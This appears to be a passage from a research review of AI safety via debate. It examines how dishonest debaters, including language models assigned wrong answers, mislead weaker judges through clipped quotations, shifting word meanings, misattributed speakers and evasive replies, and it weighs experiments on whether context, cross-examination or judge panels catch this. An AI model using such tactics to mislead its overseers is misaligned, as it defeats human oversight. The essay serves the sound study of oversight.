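A debater can play a similar trick with the word "favourable". Perhaps 40 passages say something kind about the mayor, but only 25 praise her work. If the opponent disputes the number, the claimant says "favourable" means kind. If the opponent then objects that kindness doesn't show approval of her work, the claimant says the word means praise for her work. The honest debater can explain the switch, but doing so takes up space, and judges in Barnes and Christiano's debates didn't reliably follow such explanations.

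The debate protocol therefore also includes cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the current argument. The judge sees these exchanges only if a debater quotes from them, so they take up little of the judge's time.

In the mayor example, the honest debater could ask, "Does a passage count as favourable if it calls her charming but says she ran the city badly?" If the copies consistently answer yes, the honest debater accepts the figure of 40 but argues that it doesn't show approval of her work. If they consistently answer no, the honest debater disputes the figure. If the answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge two conflicting answers.

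The method also makes a debater say what a quotation is supposed to show. Suppose the honest debater claims "No passage says the activists are at school", and the dishonest debater quotes "rich kids angry at their parents" in reply. The honest debater can ask whether the quotation shows that the activists are at school or only that they behave like children. If the dishonest debater says it shows only that they behave like children, it isn't a counterexample. If the dishonest debater says it shows they are at school, he has to defend a literal reading of "kids", and the honest debater can cite the Stanford-trained medic against it. A debater who refuses to answer shouldn't be able to rely on the quotation afterwards.

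Software can generate such questions. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that takes a model's answer and explanation, then writes yes-or-no follow-up questions along with the replies a consistent model would give. The system then compares the model's actual replies with the expected ones.

Cross-examination has weaknesses too. Copies of an honest debater may disagree about an obscure question, so a judge shouldn't treat every inconsistency as a lie. Barnes and Christiano also worry that, during training, each debater would have a reason to be unpredictable to its opponent while still agreeing with its own copies. They suspect that the resulting game has no equilibrium.

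Cross-examination also establishes only what the debater means. A debater who always says that the praise of the mayor is sincere will pass it, even if the profile is a satire.

### What fits in the transcript

The debaters can deal with some kinds of irony by dividing up the reader's understanding instead of a count. The claimant says what a careful reader would know after passage 32 and what that reader would conclude after passage 64. If the conclusion is wrong, the claimant must have made a mistake in one of the halves. The opponent picks that half, the claimant says what the reader would know in the middle of it, and so on. Irving and colleagues use this method to check long computations, with the claimant giving the computation's state at the halfway point. When the judge reads passage 63, the judge also has the claimant's note that the bridge has just fallen into the river.

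The method works only if the note is short enough. Barnes and Christiano explain that debate can't solve every problem whose state, meaning everything that has to be carried from one step to the next, is larger than the transcript the judge sees. This is because a computer could find the best moves in any debate by trying the possible continuations one at a time, using about as much memory as the transcript takes up, so a debate can't settle questions that need more memory than that. In practice, a note that is too short leaves out details and so fits several states. The claimant can then rely on one of them in the first half and another in the second, and the honest debater may be unable to say which half is wrong.

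Cross-examination relaxes this limit in theory because the full state no longer has to appear in the transcript. The honest debater can ask an earlier copy of the opponent about any detail and follow the answers to the step where they stop making sense. This extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

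The result depends on each step involving only a few details, so that the judge can check the last step. A computer's calculations meet this condition, but reading does not always. Suppose a dispute about the novel comes down to the sentence "I wept at his funeral", and whether the narrator is lying depends on forty earlier scenes. Cross-examination can establish what the claimant says about each scene, but the judge would still have to consider all forty together to decide whether to believe the narrator.

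## Does a judge with limited attention give the context its due?

The British Homeopathic Association told a parliamentary inquiry that a scientific paper had found "some evidence that homeopathic treatments are more effective than placebo". The paper immediately added that this evidence was weak because the trials were of low quality, and that better trials were more likely to find no benefit. The missing text is 205 characters long, so a debater under Michael and colleagues' rules could quote all of it in one turn. An honest debater would find it easily, since it comes straight after the quotation, but whether quoting it works depends on the judge.

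A judge who reasoned perfectly would reach the same belief whether they read the caveat along with the quotation or ten minutes later. Real judges may keep part of their first impression. Suppose a judge starts undecided and gives the correction only a share *w* of the weight it deserves, with *w* = 1 as full weight. The quotation is *L*₁ times as likely to appear if the claim is true, and the correction is *L*₂ times as likely to appear if it is false. The judge's final odds on the claim are then

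*L*₁ / *L*₂^*w*

and the honest debater wins only if *w* is greater than ln *L*₁ / ln *L*₂. If the quotation favours the claim by three to one and the correction opposes it by six to one, the judge has to give the correction at least 61% of its proper weight. If the correction opposes the claim by thirty to one, 32% is enough. An inattentive judge is therefore most dangerous when the correction was only just strong enough to begin with. The homeopathy caveat may be like this, because it weakens the evidence without flatly contradicting it.

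### Impressions that outlast the correction

In *Quoted Out of Context* (2005), the communication researcher Matthew McGlone examined contextomy, a word the journalist Milton Mayer coined for the way the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* clipped passages from the Talmud so that they seemed to advocate greed and murder. McGlone found that a clipped quotation can still affect people's impressions after they have read the original in context. A judge is in a similar position when an honest debater supplies a cancelling passage. But a judge can keep a slightly false impression and still choose the right answer, so the size of the remaining effect matters.

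The best measurements of how information keeps influencing people after it has been corrected come from experiments on retracted news. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a well-known design by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentions paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction states that the closet was empty. Many people still use the paint and gas to explain the fire, even if they remember the correction.

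Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies of this kind, with 6,527 participants. After a correction, the misinformation still had an average effect of *r* = 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. A shift of that size raises a judge's chance of a wrong answer from 50% to roughly 54%, or from 10% to about 12%.

They also found that corrections work less well if the misinformation came from a credible source, if people had heard it several times, or if time passed before the correction. All three effects could help a dishonest debater, who can quote a trustworthy document and repeat the quotation in every round. However, corrections work better when they come from the source of the original error, and a cancelling passage comes from the same document as the quotation.

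Cherry-picked quotations may be harder to correct than ordinary false reports because they often leave readers to draw the false conclusion themselves. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2016) compares implied and stated falsehoods. According to Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation*, some people read a story that named a son as a suspect, while others read a version that only implied his guilt. A correction helped both groups, but it was less effective for those who had read the implied version, and a stronger correction didn't remove the difference. The problem should be smaller in a debate, because the dishonest debater has to state the false conclusion at some point, which gives the opponent a specific claim to rebut.

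Some researchers feared that corrections could even strengthen false beliefs, an outcome they called the backfire effect. Pocket's *lol something matters* recounts how the idea caught on after two political scientists gave 130 students a mock news report about a speech on the invasion of Iraq. Conservatives who also read a correction about Iraq's missing weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that the weapons had existed. Wood and Porter (2019) then tested for the effect on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants and found no correction that reliably backfired. An honest debater therefore has little reason to fear that supplying context will make things worse.

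Some people who care a great deal about an answer resist even overwhelming evidence. Lewandowsky et al. (2012) begin their review of misinformation with the Americans who insisted that Barack Obama was born abroad, despite a Hawaiian birth certificate and announcements in local newspapers. The judge of a debate about an unfamiliar story probably doesn't care that much about the answer.

### Letting the context in at once

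In American federal courts, when one side introduces part of a statement, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the other side require the introduction, at that time, of any other part that the court should in fairness consider with it. Without the rule, the other side might have to wait for its own turn to present evidence. The committee that drafted the rule cited both the risk that excerpts can mislead and "the inadequacy of repair work when delayed" until later in the trial. The second reason is a claim about psychology, and it fits Walter and Tukachinsky's finding that delay weakens corrections.

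In an example from the committee's notes, a murder suspect admits that he owned the weapon but adds that he sold it months before the murder. If the prosecution introduces only the admission, the jury will assume that he still owned the weapon at the time. Some courts used to exclude the rest of such a statement as hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party normally can't use to prove what it asserts. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 allows the defence to introduce the rest despite a hearsay objection, and extends the rule to unrecorded spoken statements. The committee reasoned that a party who presents a distorted statement loses the right to exclude the correction. The other side can still add a passage only if it corrects a false impression of what the speaker said, not merely because it contradicts the excerpt.

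In most debate formats, the judge sees a quotation before the opponent can add context. In the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, both debaters wrote each round at the same time, so a judge who read a misleading quotation in one round would see the correction in the next round at the earliest. A debate version of Rule 106 would let the opponent attach context to a quotation before the judge saw it. To discourage debaters from leaving out important context, the added text could count against the quotation budget of the debater who omitted it.

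It is hard to decide what context to attach. In court, a trial judge can read the whole statement and decide what fairness requires, but in a hidden-text debate nobody neutral has read the document. Showing the surrounding text by software would deal with the homeopathy quotation but not with a correction in a distant appendix. If the debaters choose the context, a dishonest one could attach irrelevant text to honest quotations and use up the opponent's budget.

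### Losing track of the argument

Even if the debater supplies the context promptly, the judge has to remember the quotation it answers. In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI held debates in which people argued in free text, at first in statements of up to 350 characters. Their first judges were online workers who tended to rush. The team then recruited smart, motivated judges, who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably.

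Judges had trouble keeping track of which objections a debater had answered. Dishonest debaters exploited this by ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them or asking new ones. In many debates, both sides mostly repeated their most persuasive point in slightly different words. When the dishonest side built a misleading picture out of true claims, honest debaters seemed to do worse if they only attacked it than if they made a case of their own.

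Research on the continued influence of misinformation has found that people give up a false explanation more readily when they get another to replace it. The same is probably true of the false impression left by a misleading quotation, so after supplying the missing context, the honest debater should also tell the judge what the document as a whole supports.

The OpenAI team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Reading speed needn't be the obstacle, since someone reading 250 words a minute can read 2,500 words in that time, nearly three times the length of the longest transcript in Khan and colleagues' three-round debates. The team reduced how much the judge had to remember by narrowing the dispute each round, so that the judge decided only who had won the last round.

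These debates were about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team had also tried debates over hidden texts but chose physics partly because it forced judges to deal with unfamiliar concepts. A judge may find it easier to follow an argument about who lied to whom in a short story.

In Irving and colleagues' formal model, each additional statement the judge can follow is thought to let debate settle a wider range of questions. A judge who can reliably follow only two statements can handle a misleading quotation and its correction. But if the honest debater goes first and quotes fairly, the opponent can reply with a clipped passage that makes the fair quotation look misleading. The honest debater then needs a third statement to correct this, and a judge who can't follow it will choose the wrong side.

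Belief bias, which Irving and colleagues also discuss, affects even very short arguments. One example is "All doctors have degrees, some surgeons have degrees, so some surgeons are doctors." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, and many people fail to notice because they already believe it. In an experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Validity also affected their answers, since they accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 10% of invalid arguments with unbelievable ones.

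A judge who trusts homeopathy may therefore dismiss a good caveat. Judges are less likely to have strong opinions about a story they've never read, but a misleading quotation can give them an opinion that the correction then has to overcome.

### Do debates change judges' minds?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct beliefs that judges already hold. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each pair related to a broader belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to think that US policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research rather than an existing market. About half the judges started with the correct broader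 belief and half with the wrong one.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after the debate. The study had 507 human participants in five conditions, including consultancy and group discussion.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, the number who were correct rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). The improvement was statistically significant, but the judges started below chance, and the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%. Debate therefore corrected many errors, but this result doesn't establish that a single judge does better than a coin toss. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance.

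More confident judges were more likely to be right. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who judged alone with those who later joined a discussion, and found that 61.3% had the right answer after the debate. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but only 27.6% of judges were that confident.

Carro and colleagues tested the AI judges in two ways. In one, the models started with what they already knew. In the other, the researchers told each model to hold either the correct or the incorrect broader belief, which put initial accuracy close to 50%. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate, with an asterisk for statistically significant changes.

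| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

The paper's title is a little too pessimistic about these models. Three of the ten results are significant improvements, and none is a significant decline, though Claude Sonnet 4's drop of six points narrowly missed significance. Small open models did worse. Debate lowered Gemma-3-4B's score from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

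The averages also don't show how the models treated their assigned beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 91.4% to 93.4% with the correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the incorrect one, so debate moved it further towards its assigned belief in both cases. With the incorrect belief, GPT-5.2 also fell, from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The movement towards assigned beliefs looks like belief bias, but it may partly be role-play. The instructions asked the models to answer from the assigned perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model might see these as conflicting.

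The debates involved no hidden document or verified quotations. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already have. On that view, AI judges should gain more from debates over hidden texts, as they did in Khan and colleagues' experiments. But once a judge has accepted a misleading quotation, the honest debater has to change a belief the judge already has.

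### Warning the judge

Debate judges have several advantages over readers in experiments on retracted news, who usually have no reason to expect deception and who answer questions from memory. A debate judge knows the two sides disagree, can expect a rebuttal, and can reread the transcript before deciding. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, and to rule against any debater whom compelling evidence showed to be misleading. The researchers considered this much easier than weighing everything both sides had said.

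Some evidence suggests that such instructions help. In an experiment reported in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2014), people asked to correct errors as they read relied much less on false statements afterwards. But the method worked by encouraging readers to recall what they already knew. The judge of a hidden-text debate has nothing to recall, so they can't work out what is missing from a quotation through vigilance alone. Vigilance can only make them more willing to believe the opponent who supplies the missing context.

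Explaining how the deception worked may help more than a general warning. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) describe a 1975 experiment by Ross and colleagues, who gave people false feedback on how well they had done at an unfamiliar task. Some participants later learned that the researchers had assigned the feedback at random, but it still affected how they saw their performance. An explanation that also covered the psychological process involved was more effective. By analogy, an honest debater shouldn't just quote the homeopathy caveat. They should also point out that the claim seemed convincing only because the opponent stopped quoting just before the authors called the evidence weak.

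This also simplifies the judge's job under the one-flaw rule. They only have to decide whether the debater misled them, not how much of the original impression should remain. A judge who still feels that homeopathy probably works can see that the quotation was unfair.

But nobody argues back when researchers correct a false news report in these experiments, whereas a dishonest debater can call the caveat a technicality, repeat the quotation and change the subject. Some kinds of quotation may also be much harder to correct than the average effect of a tenth of a standard deviation suggests, and training would favour those. The psychological research is therefore a better guide to what makes corrections succeed or fail than to how often a debate judge will be wrong.

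### Pooling several judges

A majority vote among several judges can correct individual mistakes, provided the judges don't all make the same one. If each judge has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of three will be right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. But if a quotation is so misleading that each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, adding judges makes the result worse, with a majority of three right 35% of the time and a majority of seven 29%.

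Carro and colleagues got their best results with human judges when they combined the judges' votes. The accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both results are better than the 57.6% for single judges, but still far from the 90% that the OpenAI team wanted. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

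Voting among AI judges helped less. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.5% to 53.8%, which wasn't a statistically significant change, and seven copies did not do significantly better. When three copies had to discuss the debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels made up of seven copies of one model, minority judges who were right gave in to the majority 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those who were wrong. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so minority judges were more likely to give in when they were wrong. But Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in the mixed panels different demographic personas, so their experiment can't show whether the personas or the different models made the difference.

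## What have debates over hidden texts shown?

Between 2022 and 2024, several teams tested debate on QuALITY, a reading test with questions about stories of several thousand words. Each question has four possible answers. The experimenters usually kept the correct answer and the wrong one that earlier readers had found most tempting, and gave one to each side. They measured how often the judge chose the correct answer.

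Judges' accuracy is only a rough measure of whether supplying context exposes misleading quotations. A judge can choose the wrong answer after misreading the question, or the right one because the honest debater already had better evidence. The transcripts, the error analyses and the comparisons of debates with and without replies are more informative.

### Two null results in 2022

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) followed up an experiment they had run earlier that year. In the earlier experiment, online workers read one argument for each answer and short excerpts from the story, and had 90 seconds to look at the story itself. The excerpts improved their accuracy, but the arguments didn't. Neither side could reply to the other, so the experiment couldn't show whether replies help.

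In the second experiment, the researchers paid professional writers to rebut the existing arguments, and the writers could add further excerpts. The judges were the better-performing 16 from a group of 32. They had up to five minutes for each decision and could read the story during that time. They decided after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. In a comparison condition, they saw the excerpts without the arguments.

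The rebuttals made almost no difference. Judges who saw the arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the rebuttals and 72.2% afterwards. When judges saw only excerpts, they were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. In another version, judges had more reason to abstain when unsure, and correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after the rebuttals. They rose almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%, when judges saw only excerpts.

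One of the questions asked about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some people. The correct answer was delivering them unharmed to its master, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the captives arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters would feel the same way. The writer defending the correct answer replied with context, quoting the ship's other remark that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". The wrong answer's defender also wrote a rebuttal, relying partly on a five-word fragment that compared the captives to rabbits in a snare.

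However, these judges could click on any excerpt to jump to its place in the story and read the surrounding text, so they didn't need an opponent to supply the context. The result is therefore weak evidence about debates in which the judge can't see the text.

Parrish and colleagues also read the arguments about four of the stories. Writers defending a wrong answer sometimes lied or took facts out of context. The researchers thought these writers were at a strong disadvantage on factual questions. The two sides seemed more evenly matched on questions of interpretation, such as a story's mood, which a single passage is less likely to settle.

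### Human debaters in 2023

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. Nineteen people, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges between February and August 2023. The researchers restricted their results to questions that earlier readers had said required more than one or two sentences of context, to avoid debates that a single quotation could easily settle. This probably made the test harder for honest debaters, since it left out many cases where a short passage would have been enough to correct a misleading quotation.

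Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that even someone with full access to the story would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers. Judges in debates also saw less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% in consultancies.

Michael and colleagues suggest that this is because a consultant's claims are untrustworthy without evidence, while a debater's claim becomes more credible if the opponent had a chance to refute it and didn't.

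The researchers also examined every debate that the judge got wrong, about 24 in all, and labelled the causes. None of their categories is for an honest debater who lost to a misleading quotation, but several could include such cases:

- In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater failed to present important evidence from the story.
- In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made.
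- In 25%, the judge ended the debate after one round.
- In 21%, the honest debater didn't respond to the opponent.

These overlap, and the first doesn't separate a missing correction from other missing evidence. The third is more informative. Debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, so if the judge stopped after one round, any misleading quotation in those statements went unanswered. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round.

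Their format also allowed a clipped quotation to go unanswered. After the opening statements, the debaters spoke in a fixed order, and the judge could end the debate only after both had spoken, so the second debater always had the last word. How often debaters used it for such a quotation isn't known. The researchers do mention a related problem, in which the dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied.

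When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Human judges were right in 78% of the debates and 80% of the consultancies. GPT-4 used evidence poorly. Two GPT-4 debaters together produced an average of 127 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 for two people, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition. Judges therefore had few chances to see a debater use one quotation to correct another.

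### Better AI debaters in 2024

Khan and colleagues got much better results from language models, partly by having each debater write 16 versions of every argument. Another model, which hadn't read the story either, picked the version most likely to persuade the judge. The main test with human judges used 47 questions and 953 judgments. The table compares their results with those from 2023.

| Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
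|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The two teams' numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the questions, judges and rules differed. But in three of the four rows, judges did at least ten percentage points better with debate than with consultancy.

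Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all the debates that human judges got wrong, which were 12% of the total. In 67% of these, the debater arguing for the correct answer chose quotations poorly. Often that debater didn't use a passage in the story that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved something the opponent had said. These debaters also often repeated a quotation from an earlier round. In 26% of the wrong verdicts, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

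As shares of all debates, these figures are about 8% and 3%. On these questions, honest debaters lost more often because they overlooked a good quotation than because none was available. The correcting evidence may be spread across a story in more than 3% of debates, since judges may have reached the right verdict in others where it was. The 3% also depends on the researchers' choice of questions, all of which had answers that careful readers agreed on.

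Two further tests used a language model as the judge. In the first, debaters could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate because the arguments helped the dishonest side more. So with these debaters, misleading arguments seem to have been a bigger problem than misleading choices of quotation. The opposite might be true of a system trained for longer to choose deceptive quotations.

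The second test varied the number of rounds from one to six. Debaters wrote at the same time, so a one-round debate contained no replies. Accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became less accurate as the debate went on. If replies had done much to correct misleading quotations, accuracy should have improved in the second or third round. Khan and colleagues concluded that the dishonest debater was becoming more persuasive. But the model that picked the arguments rated the dishonest side's less convincing with each round, which suggests the opposite.

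Human judges may have made more use of the replies. Sixteen judges answered a questionnaire after an early set of debates. None said they usually decided after the first round, and 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

### Who was speaking in Tangier?

Khan and colleagues published one debate as an example of badly chosen quotations. In the story being debated, the narrator asks a man called Paul what he is doing on Earth. Paul says he is researching for a meat trust, since his people consider humanoid flesh a delicacy, and asks the narrator the same question. The narrator says he scouts for tourists who enjoy watching wars. Paul frowns, because wars could spoil a lot of good meat.

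The debaters argued over what Paul was doing in Tangier. The correct answer was looking for a source of protein, and the wrong one was scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The honest debater quoted the line about the meat trust. The dishonest debater quoted the line about tourists and said Paul had spoken it. The software verified both quotations.

The honest debater correctly replied that the second line was the narrator's, but offered no evidence and quoted the meat-trust line again in every round. The judge complained that neither side had produced verified text showing who said what, and chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence, partly because the dishonest debater's line was highlighted as a genuine quotation. The honest debater's line was highlighted too, and the highlighting verified the wording but not the speaker.

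The debater could have quoted the entire exchange, which is 89 words long. The instructions asked for about 100 words per turn, but the software accepted up to 150, which would have left 61 words to explain the quotation. Khan and colleagues, however, say the word limit prevented the debater from quoting the whole exchange, although a well-chosen part should have been enough.

A much shorter quotation would also have worked. In the second round, the dishonest debater added that Paul had also mentioned the meat trust. After that, both sides agreed that the first line was Paul's. The honest debater then needed only nine words from the middle of the conversation: "How about you?" "Scouting the place for thrill tourists." They show one person answering another's question, so the two lines can't both be Paul's.

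Some context would not have helped. The words "Paul frowned" come straight after the narrator's speech. If a debater had quoted the end of the speech with only those two words and no paragraph break, Paul would have looked like the speaker. The judge would also have needed Paul's next sentence, in which he objects to what he has heard.

The software could make this kind of confusion worse. It removed punctuation before comparing a quotation with the story, so it would have verified the nine words even without the quotation marks that separated the two speakers. In a dialogue, those marks may be the only sign that the speaker has changed.

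In this debate, the honest debater could have quoted a cancelling passage that was right next to the misleading quotation and fitted the word limit. It seems to have understood the context, since it attributed both lines correctly, but it didn't realise that the judge needed proof. The case therefore shows a lack of skill more than a problem with supplying context. The judge was also very unsure, which helps because unsure verdicts can be discarded. In the version of the experiment where judges read a finished debate, discarding verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

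In another published debate, the honest debater did supply the context and won. The question was about a hike that a girl called Teena took with her friend Eddie. The dishonest debater claimed that Eddie taught her about isotopes on the hike, and quoted a genuine explanation of his. The honest debater answered that this conversation happened later, at dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain what a radioisotope was. The dishonest debater didn't dispute the timing, but argued that Teena was learning throughout the story. The judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence and mentioned the dinner as a reason.

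The mother's words alone don't show where anyone was. The judge learned about the dinner from the honest debater's description, which the opponent effectively conceded. The description worked only because the opponent didn't lie about the dinner.

### Debates without replies

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and images as well as reading comprehension in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Their reading comprehension results resembled those of Khan and colleagues, but debate gave smaller gains over consultancy on the other tasks. Arnesen, Rein and Michael noted in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found that additional rounds didn't make judges more accurate.

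Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested how much the replies contributed. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to win debates against itself. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had trained on human verdicts from the two earlier projects. Each hidden-text debate had two turns. In the first, each side made its case without seeing the other's, and in the second, each could respond.

The researchers compared these debates with three versions of consultancy on 433 questions:

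| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, who might be arguing for either answer | 68% |
| Each adviser separately, with the two judgments averaged | 72% |
| Both advisers side by side, with no replies | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side could reply | 77% |

In the second version, the judge might read the adviser for answer A and put A at 80%, then separately read the adviser for answer B and put B at 70%, which leaves 30% for A. The average for A is 55%, so the final verdict is A. This helps when one side has stronger evidence, even if both advisers are persuasive.

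Debate's total advantage over a single adviser is nine percentage points. Four come from hearing a case for each answer and three from reading the two cases together. That leaves at most two points for the replies, or about nine of the 433 questions. However, the advisers' model was trained to persuade a judge without opposition, while the debaters' model was trained against an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues think that training against an opponent discouraged tricks that exploit the judge's weaknesses, and that it may explain the remaining difference.

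They suggest that the gap between 75% and 77% may be small either because the debaters didn't really refute each other or because the judge didn't benefit from their refutations.

An abridged transcript in the paper supports the first reading. The debaters disagree about whether a family is travelling as missionaries or to make money. In the second turn, each accuses the other of misinterpreting a character's words, then brings in another quotation for its own side. A judge who is told that a quotation is misleading still hasn't seen the text that makes it so. A small model may have learned the form of a rebuttal without learning to find the right passage.

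The second reading is harder to test, because it would require good rebuttals and a judge who ignored them. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a separate model for one-turn debates, and the judge was just as accurate in those as in the two-turn debates, which fits either reading.

This result also counts against the idea that the threat of a reply kept the debaters honest. If it had, debaters who never faced a reply should have used more misleading quotations, and the judge should have been less accurate. But the training was fairly short, and the debaters may never have become skilled enough at misleading quotation for the threat to matter.

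A third explanation is that replies were seldom necessary. In the hospital example, an adviser arguing that the treatment didn't reduce deaths would quote the full sentence anyway, because its second half is the best evidence for that answer. The judge would then see the cancelling passage without a reply. Replies matter more when the correcting text seems unimportant until someone misuses a quotation, as with a footnote that redefines a word. The 75% result therefore doesn't show that judges don't need context, since the side-by-side advisers may often have supplied it without trying.

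Replies may have mattered more on harder questions. The researchers had a partly trained debater choose which answer to defend, and classed a question as easy if it chose the correct one. On easy questions, the judge's accuracy was 82.5% with debate and 82.2% with side-by-side advisers. On the others, it was 65.7% with debate and 62.0% with advisers. Almost all of debate's advantage therefore came from questions with an attractive wrong answer, for which a misleading quotation may have been easier to find. However, the difference in training could also have produced this pattern.

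By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words than at the start, and the judge's accuracy had risen by four percentage points. Advisers trained without an opponent quoted less and repeated themselves more, and the judge became no more accurate. So competition encouraged debaters to show the judge more of the text, which is useful even if they rarely responded to each other's quotations.

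### A test with nothing hidden, in 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, used much newer models, but its judges could see everything. One model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second, the critic, argued that the answer was right or wrong. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

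The researchers tested five combinations of models. They scored the judges by averaging their accuracy on correct and incorrect answers, so that a judge who approved everything would do badly. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three combinations and had no clear effect in the other two. In the three that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less when a critic was present. They tended to summarise its objection as if it were a witness's testimony. One of these judges checked the answer in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

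A judge of quotations could make the same mistake. Even if an honest debater quotes the right passage, the judge may record that the two sides disagree about the story's meaning without working out whether the passage settles the disagreement.

Removing the later rebuttals had no measurable effect on the results. In the three successful combinations, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Arnesen and colleagues found something similar, but their comparison was different. Here, the critic had read the proposer's answer before writing an opening statement, so that statement was already a reply, and the researchers removed only the argument that followed. Their result suggests that one well-aimed objection can provide most of the benefit of a debate, which is encouraging for a debater who needs to make only one correction.

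The paper also suggests that some of debate's benefit in the QuALITY experiments came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check an argument, because debate's advantage was smaller when judges could read the story. If so, the honest debater in a hidden-text debate helps mainly by showing the judge the right passages, whether or not they answer anything the opponent has quoted.

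### The missing experiment

None of these experiments isolates the exchange in which one debater cherry-picks a quotation and the other replies with its context. Ought's film-review experiment came fairly close, with one expert answering another's quotations with more quotations. The Teena debate is a clear example of the exchange, but a single transcript can't show how often such replies succeed. The hidden-text experiments described here end in 2024, since neither the May 2026 study nor the October 2026 study of human and AI judges hid a document from the judge.

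Overall accuracy is not sensitive enough to fill the gap. Suppose that a misleading quotation leads to the wrong verdict in one debate in ten, and that supplying the context corrects half of these errors. Accuracy would rise by only five percentage points, say from 79% to 84%. Michael and colleagues had 154 debates between people, but researchers would need about 940 debates with replies and another 940 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

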